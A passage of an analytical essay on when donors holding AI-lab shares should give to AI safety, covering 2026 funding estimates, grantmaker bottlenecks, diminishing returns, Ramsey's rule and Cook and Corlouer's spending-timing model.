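Other donors will lower the value of a grant by an amount that depends on how much new money reaches AI safety each year and how much the field can spend well in that time (its absorption). Published figures for both differ in what they include.

### Safety giving in 2026

One unofficial estimate, made some months before Anthropic's listing, puts donations to AI safety nonprofits at about $1.6 billion in 2026, of which about $1.2 billion comes from Coefficient Giving. The writer was somewhat selective about which groups to count, and thought the total had been growing by a factor of about 1.6 a year.

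Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* lists commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In it, the head of the funder's AI and biosecurity grants expects more than $1 billion in 2026, with $352 million committed in August alone. These figures cover technical safety research, security and "fieldbuilding" (bringing people into the field), but not biosecurity, which accounts for more than $150 million so far this year. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that Coefficient Giving funds, gives a higher figure for 2025, over $400 million, perhaps because it includes policy grants. In the spring, a Coefficient Giving hiring notice gave a figure of "around $1 billion" for AI safety and biosecurity together, so the funder has either raised its plans since or drawn the boundary differently.

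Someone also compiled an unofficial list of funders in the summer. Many of its 2026 figures are guesses, such as a doubled half-year total.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million |
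| Survival and Flourishing Fund, backed by Jaan Tallinn | $35 million | $30 million |
| Six smaller funders | about $30 million | about $60 million |
| Total | about $550 million | about $1.8 billion |

The total counts some money twice, because funders give to each other. The OpenAI Foundation's share also includes money for work on biosecurity and on AI's effects on young people. Without the foundation, the total is about $1.5 billion, so $1.6 billion looks about right.

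The growth rate looks too low for the past year, when the listed total more than tripled, but it is closer to the average over a longer period. 80,000 Hours estimates that safety giving was about $9 million in 2017, and growing from there to $1.6 billion means multiplying by about 1.8 each year.

Funders also commit money before safety groups spend it. Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Safety groups will therefore spend less than $1.6 billion in 2026, and they will still be using some of this year's money to pay salaries in 2028.

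### The money that may arrive

The most quoted forecast comes from Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. According to the technology site TNW, she started with the roughly $370 billion that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's staff had between them for philanthropy in May, and applied a 10% annual payout to get $37 billion a year. 80,000 Hours gives her range as $37 billion to $100 billion a year. At the listing price, the founders' pledge, the staff pledges with the company match, and the foundation's stake total about $400 billion, slightly more than her starting figure. But the 10% payout rate is an assumption, and more than half of the assets are the OpenAI Foundation's unlisted shares.

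Her forecast covers every cause. For AI safety alone, the writer of the $1.6 billion estimate expects more than $100 billion in total, valued in today's money. Most of it would come from Anthropic shares, and the writer built up that part as follows:

- founders own about 10% of the company and will spend 17% of that on good safety work;
- staff own about 25% and will spend 14% of that well;
- other investors own about 66%, safety donors hold 5% of that, and those donors will spend 70% of their part well.

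The products add up to about 7.5% of Anthropic, which the writer rounds down to 7%. At a value of $1.5 trillion, that is $105 billion. These are quick guesses, and each one has a large effect on the total. If staff spend 7% well instead of 14%, the total falls by $26 billion. A similar estimate in the spring was also near $100 billion, but its author mentioned a colleague who thought $40 billion.

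If donors paid out a tenth of the money each year, $100 billion would supply $10 billion, about six times the 2026 total. $40 billion would supply $4 billion, or two and a half times that total.

### What stands between a donation and useful work

Somebody has to find and judge a research project before money can pay for it. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, thinks this step holds back most of the money. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), he estimates that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would move more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. He writes that if the organisation hires one person fewer, those millions usually "just sit in an account for another year".

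An unofficial count in the spring found 30 to 60 people worldwide doing serious evaluation of AI safety grants. With $1.6 billion to give, each would handle $27 million to $53 million. At the same pace, giving $10 billion a year would require about 190 to 375 evaluators.

The best evidence for Muehlhauser's view comes from Coefficient Giving's hiring. Its technical safety team roughly tripled in a year, and its grants rose from $40 million to more than $140 million. Someone who worked there thought the grants' effect per dollar stayed about the same. That person is an interested party, and nobody can measure the effect of a safety grant very well, but the staff would probably have noticed if they had been running out of good projects.

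Decisions have become faster for some applicants. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to start an institute 12 days after the first conversation, and a typical grant now needs only one person's approval besides the investigator's. But evaluations there regularly take months, according to *What's wrong with grantmaking?*. Muehlhauser's teams now spend more time identifying missing organisations and recruiting people to found them, which takes far more staff time per dollar granted than answering applications. They closed an open call for proposals to make room for this work.

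Several readers doubted that grantmakers are so scarce. The blogger Scott Alexander, who sometimes helps choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, named five groups that he thought could use another $10 million, including METR and MATS. He also asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't use temporary advisers, as that fund does, to give away millions after a month or two of work. Muehlhauser replied that a good group can stay short of money because it wants other funders, because its extra plans fall below Coefficient Giving's standard, because it has grown since its last grant, or because it is waiting in the queue. The engineer can ask a group which of these reasons applies. Every reason except falling below the standard favours a donor who can decide in a week.

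Marcus Abramovitch, another commenter, estimated that there was one grantmaker for every 28 people working on AI safety. He thought one grantmaker could handle more than that, and suggested that some grantmakers should do research or policy work instead. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker answered that the number of grantmakers should be compared with the number of people who would work on safety if funded, but nobody knows how many people that is.

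Even good grantmakers need founders to fund. Coefficient Giving once funded two researchers who were leaving a large lab. Catherine Brewer, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker, told 80,000 Hours that it would probably have lost them if it had decided more slowly, because both had other offers. In September it started Project Tailwind to find founders, including among lab staff. More grantmaking time can produce more founders, so Muehlhauser treats the shortages of grantmakers and founders as partly the same problem.

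New groups then need managers. *What's the case for hiring more grantmakers* argues that, throughout AI safety, senior people who can set a strategy and build a team are much scarcer than bright beginners. Muehlhauser has hired grantmakers straight from university, but says he can take on only so many before he needs more people to manage them. More money can raise managers' salaries quickly, but new managers still need years to gain experience.

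Trained researchers are also in short supply. If funding grows faster than their number, safety groups will bid against each other and against the labs, and part of the new money will go to paying the same people more. Coefficient Giving already encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries. Higher salaries can attract people who would otherwise work at a lab, but they also mean that doubling a budget buys less than double the work.

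Safety groups can spend a lot of money quickly on computing power because it needs few staff. A group that tests Claude or a GPT model usually has to buy access at the price the lab sets, and a group that trains its own models competes with the labs for chips. If access or chips become more expensive, the field will absorb more money without doing more research. Some of the money that Anthropic staff give to safety research will go back to Anthropic as revenue.

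#### Money that stays where it is

Donors who can't find an adviser often leave money in a donor-advised fund. Across the United States, these funds held more than $326 billion in 2024, and over a third of the accounts made no grants in a typical year. The companies that run them have little reason to encourage faster giving. According to Fortune, they usually charge fees on the assets they hold, and Fidelity has earned more than $1 billion in five years from running its charitable arm. Advisers can also help get this money granted. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, by a former grantmaker, suggests that funders make more grants when someone can find and vet projects for them.

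### Kaufman's argument for giving before the flood

Jeff Kaufman directs SecureBio Detection, a biosecurity group, and normally gives away half his income. In December 2025 he was considering giving more, out of savings, because he expected Anthropic's staff to have a lot to give soon. In his example in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, he has $200,000 to give to a charity that will receive $1 million from other donors this year and $10 million next year. If he gives it all now, the charity gets $1.2 million this year and $10 million next year. If he splits it evenly between the two years, the charity gets $1.1 million and then $10.1 million.

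The two plans differ only in when Kaufman gives the second $100,000. That money does three to nine times as much good this year as next, depending on η. Kaufman simply thought the charity could make better use of $1.2 million followed by $10 million. He knew from running a programme that scaling one up takes time, so he especially favoured gifts that prepare a group to use larger sums later. He also wished he had given more to 80,000 Hours before Coefficient Giving began to fund it.

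The influx of money he expected is now nearer and larger. A prediction market had put the median date for a listing at June 2027, but the listing came seven months earlier, at five times the $300 billion valuation he had mentioned. Coefficient Giving now argues similarly that money received today is worth more than money that arrives in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan.

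One commenter objected that large funders can also anticipate the increase in donations, and should move money from later years to earlier ones until a dollar does about equal good in each. An individual would then gain little by hurrying. Suppose a funder in Kaufman's example moves $2 million forward, so that others give $3 million this year and $8 million next year. The donor's second $100,000 would then do about 2.6 times as much good now as later at η = 1, and 1.6 times as much at η = 0.5. Coefficient Giving's huge increase in 2026 looks like this kind of shift. It hasn't been enough to equalize the good a dollar does across years, partly because of limited staff time, which the funder says is the main constraint on its growth.

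Most of the engineer's shares can be sold starting next spring, when her colleagues' can too, so the charities she likes may hear from all of them in the same month. Money from the 45,000 shares she can sell earlier could reach a group before that, and Kaufman's argument applies most strongly to that money.

### What a tenfold rise does to the last dollar

If safety giving keeps growing by a factor of 1.6 each year, the field's yearly funding, G, will be about ten times as large in five years, or roughly $16 billion. The last dollar would then do 10 to the power −η times as much good as it does today, which is 32% as much if η = 0.5 and 10% if η = 1.

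A field with more grantmakers, managers and researchers can use more money equally well, so its capacity isn't fixed, as assumed above. Let K be that capacity, the yearly funding the field could spend as well as it spends $1.6 billion now. The value of the last dollar is then proportional to (G ÷ K) to the power −η. The table shows what that dollar would buy, compared with $1 today.

| Change in funding and capacity | η = 0.5 | η = 1 |
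|---|---|---|
| Funding ×10, capacity unchanged | $0.32 | $0.10 |
| Funding ×10, capacity ×3 | $0.55 | $0.30 |
| Funding ×10, capacity ×10 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Funding ×1.5, capacity ×3 | $1.41 | $2.00 |

The decline in the top row, spread over five years, means that a grant loses 21% of its value a year at η = 0.5 and 37% a year at η = 1. To make up for crowding alone, shares would have to return 26% a year in the first case and 58% in the second. If capacity triples, the required returns drop to 13% and 27%. Adding too-late risk with an h of 15% raises the 27% to 50%.

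The evidence on η conflicts. The writer who gave the $100 billion estimate in the spring thought that doubling the rate of safety giving would roughly halve the value of the last dollar, which means η = 1. Coefficient Giving's technical team gave away three and a half times as much with no visible drop in value per dollar, which suggests η is near zero. Both can be right, because the team was short of staff in 2024. Its extra grants were ones it would have made earlier with more staff, and its hiring raised K along with G. A tenfold rise across the whole field will use up that kind of backlog.

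### Grants that widen capacity

Some grants mainly raise K by paying to train researchers, start organisations, or hire and advise grantmakers. Others, such as a renewal for an established lab or money for computing, mainly use it. Many do some of both, since a lab that hires ten junior researchers will have several experienced ones a few years later.

At η = 0.5, the total good the field does is proportional to the square root of capacity (K) times grants (G), so an extra dollar of capacity is worth G ÷ K times as much as an extra dollar of ordinary grants. Today that ratio is 1 by definition. If funding rises tenfold and capacity triples, it becomes 3.3. Building capacity now therefore raises the value of money that other people will give later, which is a better reason to hurry than crowding is.

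Suppose the engineer gives $300,000 in early 2027 to help a new group hire someone who can vet grants, and that person directs $10 million in 2028 that would otherwise have waited a year. If a dollar granted in 2028 does 20% more good than one granted in 2029, the gift adds the equivalent of about $1.7 million in 2028 grants. The $10 million is a third of Muehlhauser's lower figure for a new grantmaker. The gift fails if the group can't find a good person, or if that person only recommends projects that others would have funded anyway.

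For grants that use capacity, the donor should wait only when a group tells her it can't use the money yet, and then usually only for months. A group that can't hire before the autumn gains no more from a gift in March than from one in August, and if she gives in March anyway, it may ask Coefficient Giving for less. Waiting until 2029 for the field to grow helps only if its capacity grows faster than its funding, and in most forecasts funding grows faster.

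The OpenAI Foundation and the largest donors have more reason to wait because their own gifts would drive up G. A foundation that tried to grant $10 billion to safety in 2027 would be paying for the top row of the table. It could still spend heavily on capacity.

### If the flood is smaller, later or goes elsewhere

The bottom row of the table shows what happens if Kaufman was wrong. Groups expand because they expect new money, the money doesn't come, and a dollar in 2029 does more good than a dollar now. Something similar has already happened in AI safety.

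In early 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the crypto exchange FTX, started a charitable programme called the Future Fund, which promised large sums to groups linked with effective altruism, including many in AI safety. One participant recalled, without being sure of the figure, that safety funding about doubled. People left paid jobs to start new organisations. In November FTX collapsed, and Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year sentence for fraud. Some groups never got the promised grants they had counted on, and others faced demands to return money they had already received, because it might belong to FTX's customers. Funding fell back to about its old level, but more people were now competing for it, so projects that would have won a grant a year earlier no longer did. The same participant guessed that hundreds of people may have made career moves they came to regret.

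Unlike FTX, Anthropic has real revenue, and its staff acquired their shares legally. Kaufman told Transformer, in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, that nobody would claw back employees' gifts even if the AI industry collapsed. A fall in Anthropic's share price would therefore threaten a group's future grants but not the money it has already received. But a plan that relies on future grants from Anthropic donors still depends on one share price, as a plan that relied on the Future Fund depended on FTX.

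The money could also come slowly. David Callahan, who edits the news site Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people tend to give little at first because "they're busy". Before Moskovitz and Mark Zuckerberg, most technology founders turned to philanthropy long after their companies went public. Adam Nash, who runs the donor-advised fund provider Daffy, expects AI staff to be quicker. He said in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that they are already giving, but his company benefits from their accounts.

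Much of the money will go to other causes. One post in the Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work*, a series about AI wealth and global poverty, argues that donors could spend $50 billion a year effectively, which is more than Ransohoff's whole lower forecast. Some charities are preparing. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by phone, has raised money for more handsets because it can't pay recipients who don't have one. A donor who cares about both AI and poverty may find it easier to give to poverty charities.

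The new money will probably be spread unevenly within AI safety. Transformer expects Anthropic donors to favour evaluations, alignment research and practical policy work over groups that want to stop AI development, such as PauseAI. Crowding will therefore be worst in technical research. Kaufman's argument for giving early applies less to a donor who supports a campaign that most Anthropic staff dislike, since few of them will fund it. She may still want to give early if a vote is coming.

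The case in the bottom row is a reason to keep a reserve in something other than lab shares. The reserve could cover a year of salaries at two or three groups that have expanded. The engineer can also tell those groups now how much they can count on and for how long, which a group with staff to pay may value as much as the money.

### Whether the last dollar stays useful

Some people who expect a large influx of money still think extra funding will do a lot of good. The writer who put 2026 giving at $1.6 billion thinks the field is spending too little, and that another $1 billion for safety nonprofits would lower the chance of an AI takeover by about 0.15 percentage points. The writer also calculates that funding these nonprofits until superintelligence would cost only about $7 billion in today's money, assuming spending grows by a factor of 1.6 each year while investments double. If investments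 return 30% a year instead, just five years of that spending would cost about $12 billion, which is still a small part of $100 billion.

The writer would save the rest to buy AI labour and computing during an intelligence explosion, and estimates the benefit at about 0.04 percentage points per $1 billion after allowing for growth in the meantime. So a dollar saved does about a quarter as much good as one granted today. If η is 1, the field could raise its yearly giving nearly fourfold, to about $6 billion, before saving became the better use of the next dollar. With more skilful investing, the estimated benefit of saving rises to about 0.1 points per $1 billion, and the limit on yearly giving falls to $2.4 billion. The writer calls these estimates unstable.

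Donors could buy computing for safety researchers now. *Just Compute* proposes a nonprofit that would own chips and give researchers time on them. This would need few grantmakers per dollar and might slow the labs slightly by using chips they could otherwise buy. One critic asked why researchers would want credits at one data centre instead of cash. Prizes are another way to spend a lot with little vetting, because the funder pays only for results. The Ansari XPRIZE offered $10 million for a private spacecraft, and 26 teams spent more than $100 million trying to win it. But much safety research has no test as clear as whether a spacecraft reaches space.

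Some charities outside AI have received large gifts without being overwhelmed. A commentary in Fortune (2026) cites MacKenzie Scott, who has given more than $26 billion since 2019, mostly in large gifts that charities may spend as they like. She gave to existing organisations in many fields, most of which had experienced managers and a backlog of work they couldn't afford. AI safety has far fewer groups like that. Giving away $10 billion a year at $10 million per group would take a thousand of them.

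## Calculating a spending rate for a whole fortune

The break-even test covers one dollar for one year. Someone with billions in lab shares has to plan for many years at once, because money granted this year can't grow for the next. Such a plan usually sets a spending rate, the share of the remaining fortune that the donor grants in a year.

Suppose a foundation holds $10 billion of lab shares, plans to grant all of it to AI safety, and is the field's only funder. The last assumption is unrealistic, but it simplifies the mathematics.

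### Ramsey's rule

In 1928 the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out how much a nation should save. Economists now use his method for anyone who has to spread spending over time, including donors. It needs three numbers:

- r, the return on the fortune;
- δ (delta), the yearly rate at which grants lose value for any reason except the field's own funding growing;
- η, the speed of diminishing returns.

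Ramsey thought it ethically indefensible to care less about a good thing only because it happens later, and δ doesn't have to include that impatience. For a safety donor, δ is mostly too-late risk. The middle view's h of 11% and an 8% yearly fall in the value of grants for other reasons combine to a δ of about 20%. Crowding doesn't belong in δ, because η already accounts for it.

If the foundation has planned well, its last dollar does the same good in every year. Otherwise it could gain by moving money from one year to another. A dollar it holds grows at r, while the good each dollar does falls at δ, and falls further at η × g if yearly grants grow at g. These balance when g = (r − δ)/η. A foundation that always grants the same share s of its fortune sees both the fortune and its grants grow at r − s. Setting r − s equal to (r − δ)/η gives

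s = (rη − r + δ)/η

Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, proves that this is the best rate for a sole funder whenever it is above zero. All the rates compound continuously, so an r of 40% means a gain of 49% over a full year. With δ at 20%, the rule gives these spending rates:

| Return (r) | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 20% | 15% |
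| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 0% | 20% | 30% |
| 80% | Below 0% | 20% | 50% |

A higher return makes waiting more rewarding. It also makes the foundation richer, so it can afford larger grants both now and later. When η is below 1, extra money stays useful even in large amounts, so the reward for waiting matters more. When η is above 1, the foundation will already have more money in later years than it can use well, so it should grant more now. At η = 1 the two effects cancel, so a donor who accepts that value can set a spending rate without forecasting Anthropic's share price.

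The zero in the table isn't a usable spending plan, because no best schedule exists at a rate of zero or less. The foundation could improve on any schedule by waiting longer, but it would do no good if it waited forever. Such a rate is a sign that the inputs can't all stay right for long, since no company returns 40% a year indefinitely.

At an r of 40% and an η of 1, the foundation grants $2 billion a year at first and $5.4 billion a year after five years, when its fortune is $27 billion. At an η of 2, it grants $3 billion a year at first and $4.9 billion a year after five years. The lower starting rate eventually pays out more per year, but only if the shares keep growing in value and AI hasn't yet arrived.

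Trammell also calculates the loss from granting at the wrong rate. If η is 1 and the right rate is 20% a year, granting 10% a year is as bad as losing 18% of the fortune on the first day. Granting 40% is as bad as losing 26%, and granting 5% is as bad as losing 47%. A donor can therefore tolerate being off by a factor of two, but not by a factor of four.

#### A shortcut when η is 1

At η = 1 the best rate is simply 1 divided by the average number of years for which the donor expects grants to stay useful. This works even if the risk changes from year to year. Here are the rates for the three views of when AGI arrives, counting only arrival risk and starting from January 2027:

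| View | Same risk every year | Rising risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fast: median at the end of 2028 | 35% | 47% |
| Middle: median in October 2032 | 12% | 16% |
| Slow: median in 2050 | 3% | 4% |

Someone with the slow view can reasonably spend like an ordinary endowed foundation, but someone with the fast view should grant a third to a half of the fortune every year, whatever return they expect from the shares.

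### Why a risky share breaks the rule

The rule treats r as certain and constant, but a holder of Anthropic shares has an average return with enormous swings around it. In the standard model of share prices, a fortune held entirely in a share with an average return of r and a volatility of σ is as good as a fortune with a safe return of r − ησ²/2. Take an r of 40%, a σ of 70% and the same δ of 20%:

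| η | Safe return that would be as good | Spending rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28% | 12% |
| 1 | 16% | 20% |
| 2 | −9% | 5.5% |

At η = 2 the spending rate falls from 30% to 5.5%. A foundation that would suffer badly from a year of low grantmaking has to hold back grants in case the shares crash. It would do better to sell them and move everything into a safe asset that pays 4%, because it could then grant 12% a year. Holding a single volatile stock is therefore inconsistent with believing that η is high.

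The rule also ignores any covariance between the share price and the value of grants. *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020) studies a more general case, in which the return, the discount rate and the cost of doing good can change over time and move together. A constant spending rate is not necessarily best in that case, and a donor would have to specify how the three move together before calculating a rate.

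Another problem with applying Ramsey's rule to AI safety is that it assumes a year's grants do good only in that year, but a safety grant made in 2027 pays for knowledge and trained people that may still matter in 2033.

### Research and influence as stocks

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models grants whose effects accumulate. A single funder controls all the money for AI safety and wants to raise the chance that AGI goes well. Each year, the funder divides its spending between research and influence. Research covers technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models. Influence is how much control the funder has over how others develop AI, through personal contacts or laws.

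Let M be the funder's money, R its stock of research and I its stock of influence, and let x and y be yearly spending on research and influence, in millions of dollars. With the main inputs filled in, the yearly changes are:

M′ = rM − x − y

R′ = x^0.3 − 0.03R

I′ = c × y^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

Doubling the research budget raises the yearly addition to research by only 23%, because 2^0.3 is 1.23. Doubling the influence budget adds 15%. The exponents, 0.3 for research and 0.2 for influence, correspond to η values of 0.7 and 0.8 in the break-even test. Research loses 3% of its value each year as methods go out of date, while influence loses half its value in 2.8 years. Funders who already have influence find it easier to gain more, so the growth of I depends on I itself. The factor c is what a dollar of influence spending buys compared with 2015. Cook and Corlouer put it at 60% in 2022 and assume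 it will eventually fall to 2% as companies and governments compete for the same influence.

The two stocks combine into "preparedness", S:

S = (0.6R^0.3 + 0.4I^0.3)^(1/0.3)

A funder can partly make up for weak influence with more research, but not fully. The chance that AGI goes well, Q, then follows an S-shaped curve:

Q = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

Here l sets how steep the curve is, and S₀ is the level of preparedness at which the chance reaches one half. Extra work helps a great deal near S₀ but barely helps far below it, and above S₀ the problem is mostly solved. The funder chooses x and y for every year to maximize Q, averaged over all the dates on which AGI might arrive. Q counts for 2% less with each year of delay, to allow for other catastrophes.

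The model takes about 40 inputs. One of its two writers made the published estimates, spending as little as five minutes on some of them. The estimates start with $4 billion, growing by 20% a year at first and by 8.5% in the long run. The estimated chance that AGI would have gone well if it had arrived in 2022 is 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case.

The table shows the average share of the fortune that the funder should have granted each year from 2022 to 2030. The figures in brackets show how much better the best schedule did than granting a constant 4%.

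| Difficulty | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (38%) | 18% (18%) | 15% (12%) |
| Medium | 30% (39%) | 12% (15%) | 10% (12%) |
| Hard | 35% (12%) | 6% to 8% (6%) | 5% to 9% (2%) |

The rates are ranges because Cook and Corlouer give slightly different figures in different places. About half of the money went to research and half to influence. Spending on influence fell faster after 2030 as its price rose.

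A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is near and slower spending if it is far off. In the near case, the funder starts on the flat lower part of the curve and has to spend quickly to reach the steep part. In the far case, the funder can save for years and move up the curve later with more money. The gain in the bottom right corner of the table is so small because one schedule does about as well as another on a flat stretch of the curve.

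These rates are higher than Ramsey's rule would give. In 2022, a median AGI forecast of 2030 was about eight years away, and the shortcut for η = 1 gives 9% to 12% at that distance. Much of the difference arises because research stays useful, so a result from 2023 helps whether AGI arrives in 2025 or 2035. The rising price of influence also contributes. The S-curve reverses one of the rule's conclusions as well. With an η of 0.7 or 0.8, the funder spends more now under Ramsey's rule if returns are lower, but Cook and Corlouer found that slower growth called for less spending now, since a poorer funder takes longer to reach the steep part of the curve.

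#### How far to trust the results

The starting $4 billion was about an eighth of the $32.3 billion that Cook and Corlouer attributed to the whole effective altruism movement. That total included Sam Bankman-Fried's $17 billion, and they published on 24 October 2022, less than three weeks before FTX went bankrupt. Without his fortune, the same proportion gives $1.9 billion. In the model, halving the starting money cuts the average chance of success from about 32% to 22%, and a funder with much less money should also grant a smaller share of it each year.

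The assumption of fixed diminishing returns matters more for a donor in 2027. In the model, a funder can raise spending tenfold overnight and still get the usual 23% extra for each doubling. Granting the model's 30% of $4 billion would have meant $1.2 billion a year. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, had granted $80 million for AI risk in 2021, and the Future Fund had granted about $31 million since it began, which together make roughly a tenth of that amount. Coefficient Giving expects to reach about $1.2 billion in 2026, after four years of hiring. Cook and Corlouer noted that grantmakers' time was already the bottleneck and that early grants could ease it, but their equations represent neither.

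Some readers thought the advice must be wrong. One suspected that spending so much so quickly would do harm, such as giving the movement a reputation for waste, and noted that the model assumes worthwhile projects never run out and only slowly decline in quality. Another thought it was the right kind of model for a funder who controls the whole budget, and the best starting point for others, but he found mistakes that he thought were large enough to make its numbers unreliable.

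Cook and Corlouer thought their model's biggest weakness was its treatment of research that the funder doesn't pay for. If universities, governments and the labs do most of the safety work, the funder's spending schedule hardly matters. They also assume that grants can't delay AGI, which leaves out the main aim of many policy groups.

On 29 November 2022 they added a rerun that treats nearly all the inputs as uncertain and lets the fortune shrink in some futures. Among schedules with one permanent rate, 4% to 6% a year did best. Among those with one rate until 2030 and another afterwards, the best was about 8% and then 6%. A permanent rate has to work whether AGI comes in 2028 or takes decades, which probably explains why it is so much lower than 30%. The rerun used few samples, but its 8% is probably the best single figure from the 2022 work for a donor who doesn't trust any one set of inputs.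 It is still about three to eight times the 1% to 3% that Cook and Corlouer estimated funders were granting then.

### Holding money for a clear warning

A donor might grant slowly in ordinary years and keep a reserve for when AGI is clearly close. Cook and Corlouer call that moment a "fire alarm" and assume funders then know exactly how long they have left. Compared with no warning, the result is 36% better if funders can spend 10% of their money in the six months after the alarm, and 56% better if they can spend 20% over a year.

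Those gains are large considering how little Cook and Corlouer expected late money to achieve. They thought only a few researchers, perhaps inside one lab, would have the information to do useful work by then, so they gave late research spending an exponent of 0.05 instead of 0.3. They also thought a funder could spend only about a tenth of its money because it might doubt the warning, hold assets it couldn't sell quickly, or pay slowly.

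One reader noticed that the value of late spending depends on the unit of money. For $400 million measured in millions, late money gives 400^0.05 = 1.3 and early money gives 400^0.3 = 6.0, so late money does much less. Measured in billions, the values are 0.4^0.05 = 0.96 and 0.4^0.3 = 0.76, so late money does more. The model uses millions, which puts the effect in the intended direction, but the effect sizes of 36% and 56% are close to arbitrary. This mistake doesn't affect the rates in the earlier table, which assume no spending after a warning.

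The work is also inconsistent on how a reserve affects ordinary spending, so a donor has to settle this on other grounds. In the main model, the prospect of a warning raised the best spending rate before the warning, but in the notes to the rerun, Cook and Corlouer expected that removing the warning would raise the rate.

Trading rules mostly prevent Anthropic staff from waiting for a warning before they sell. An employee could need five months to make her first sale if the warning came just after a window for filing trading plans had closed. In a six-month emergency, that would leave about one month to choose grants and pay them. A reserve for such a moment has to be in cash or a diversified donor-advised fund beforehand, and the people who would spend it also need to be in place. The warning may also be much vaguer than the model assumes. The break-in at Hugging Face and the training pauses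 of 2026 alarmed many people, but nobody could tell from them when AGI would arrive.

### A model that never exceeds 5% a year

An older and simpler model, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives much lower rates. In the model, a funder decides once a decade, for two centuries, how much of its capital to spend on safety research, and invests the rest. The funder doesn't know when AGI will arrive or how much research it will take to make it safe. Everyone dies if the funder hasn't paid for enough research by the time AGI arrives. Otherwise, the funder does further good with whatever money is left.

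With a median date of 2050, the funder should spend almost nothing at first, then about 3% a year as the date comes within a few decades. With a median a century away, it should spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year. Even with a median ten years away, the best rate was 5% a year for the first decade and 1% to 2% after that.

Most of the gap with Cook and Corlouer comes from how the models value money left over when AGI arrives. In the decade-by-decade model, that money goes on doing good in proportion to its logarithm, so spending it early gives up some of that good even if the research succeeds. Cook and Corlouer's model gives it no value. An earlier version of the decade-by-decade model also gave it no value, and the funder in that version spent a much larger share each decade, sometimes the whole fortune at once.

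The other differences also favour patience. In the model, money turns into research instantly and at any scale, so a funder loses nothing by waiting until the last decade. The model doesn't include influence, so influence can't become more expensive. The possible dates for AGI extend so far that a funder with a 30-year median still has to keep money in case AGI arrives much later. The funder also chooses how much to spend only once a decade, so it can't rush spending in the first two or three years, which is what a donor with the fast view most needs to do.

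So the choice between 5% and 30% depends largely on whether money will still matter once AGI exists. Cook has since guessed that money most likely won't be useful after superintelligence, and that donors should therefore give more aggressively. MacAskill would disagree, since he expects some of the best uses of money to come during and after the transition. A donor whose grants are meant to prevent a catastrophe should lean towards Cook's view, because little of that work will be left to do afterwards.

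#### Spending on people instead of research

Money that trains people or builds organisations behaves more like an investment than like spending. A reader commented on the simpler model to ask how it would treat labour, and the model's writer tried some numbers. By that calculation, a field that had 1% of the workers it needed, could expand at 20% a year, and expected AGI around 2050 should put everyone into recruiting and training until 2050 and only then start moving people to research. The writer wasn't sure the method was sound, and following it literally would have left the field with no safety research in 2026.

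Cook and Corlouer made a second model along these lines. The funder owns a stock of things that grow, such as skills, knowledge and trust, and uses it up on work that helps immediately but loses half its value in about 17 months. With a 2030 median, the funder should use up 5% to 10% of the stock each year, and with later medians no more than about 3%. These rates aren't directly comparable to the 25% to 35% in their main model, because some spending, such as a grant that trains a researcher, adds to the stock instead of using it up. A donor can reasonably apply a high rate to grants that add to the stock and a lower one to work that will be out of date in two years.

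### Patient and impatient donors

All these models have one funder, but AI safety has dozens. Trammell's 2024 paper models two donors who care about the same cause and differ only in how much they discount the future. Even if the difference is slight, the impatient donor pays for everything until her money runs out, and the patient donor grants nothing before then and pays for everything after. He waits because the earlier years already have more money than he thinks they should.

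Suppose impatient donors have $90 billion for AI safety and patient donors have $10 billion. Everyone thinks there is a 20% yearly risk that AI arrives and makes the money useless. The impatient donors discount by a further 5% a year, the patient ones don't, and η is 1. By Trammell's formulas, the impatient donors start by spending about $25 billion a year and run out after 9.3 years. If both groups had to fix their plans in advance, the impatient donors' money would last 10 years. Without fixed plans, they spend faster because they know the patient donors will take over when their money runs out.

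Disagreement about timelines has the same effect as differences in patience, since both go into δ. Donors who expect AGI in 2029 therefore count as less patient than donors who expect it in 2050. Donors also differ in patience itself. Trammell cites a survey of effective altruist donors by Elsey and Moss, in which 44% of the 377 people who answered the question didn't discount the future at all, while 10% discounted it by 5% a year or more. A law that forced a patient donor with a tiny share of the money to spend early would be almost as bad for him as confiscation.

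In the example, there is an 84% chance that AI arrives during the 9.3 years of waiting. The patient donors still wait because, at η = 1, a year with no funding is infinitely bad, and if AI has not arrived by then, theirs is the only money left. That makes sense in a model with a fixed pot of money. In AI safety, new donors appear every year, so the field is very unlikely to be without funding in 2036, and the reward for being the last funder mostly disappears.

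The argument also works only if the impatient donors are spending too fast, and they aren't. If the field's present and future fortune is worth about $100 billion, the $1.6 billion it receives in 2026 is a spending rate of 1.6%. At η = 1, a patient donor who thought the yearly arrival risk was only 5% would want the whole field to spend 5% a year. He would therefore think the field is spending too little now, and he would gain nothing by holding back. A patient donor should hold only if he believes that η is well below 1 and that returns will stay high, and in that case, under Ramsey's rule, he should wait even if he were the only funder.

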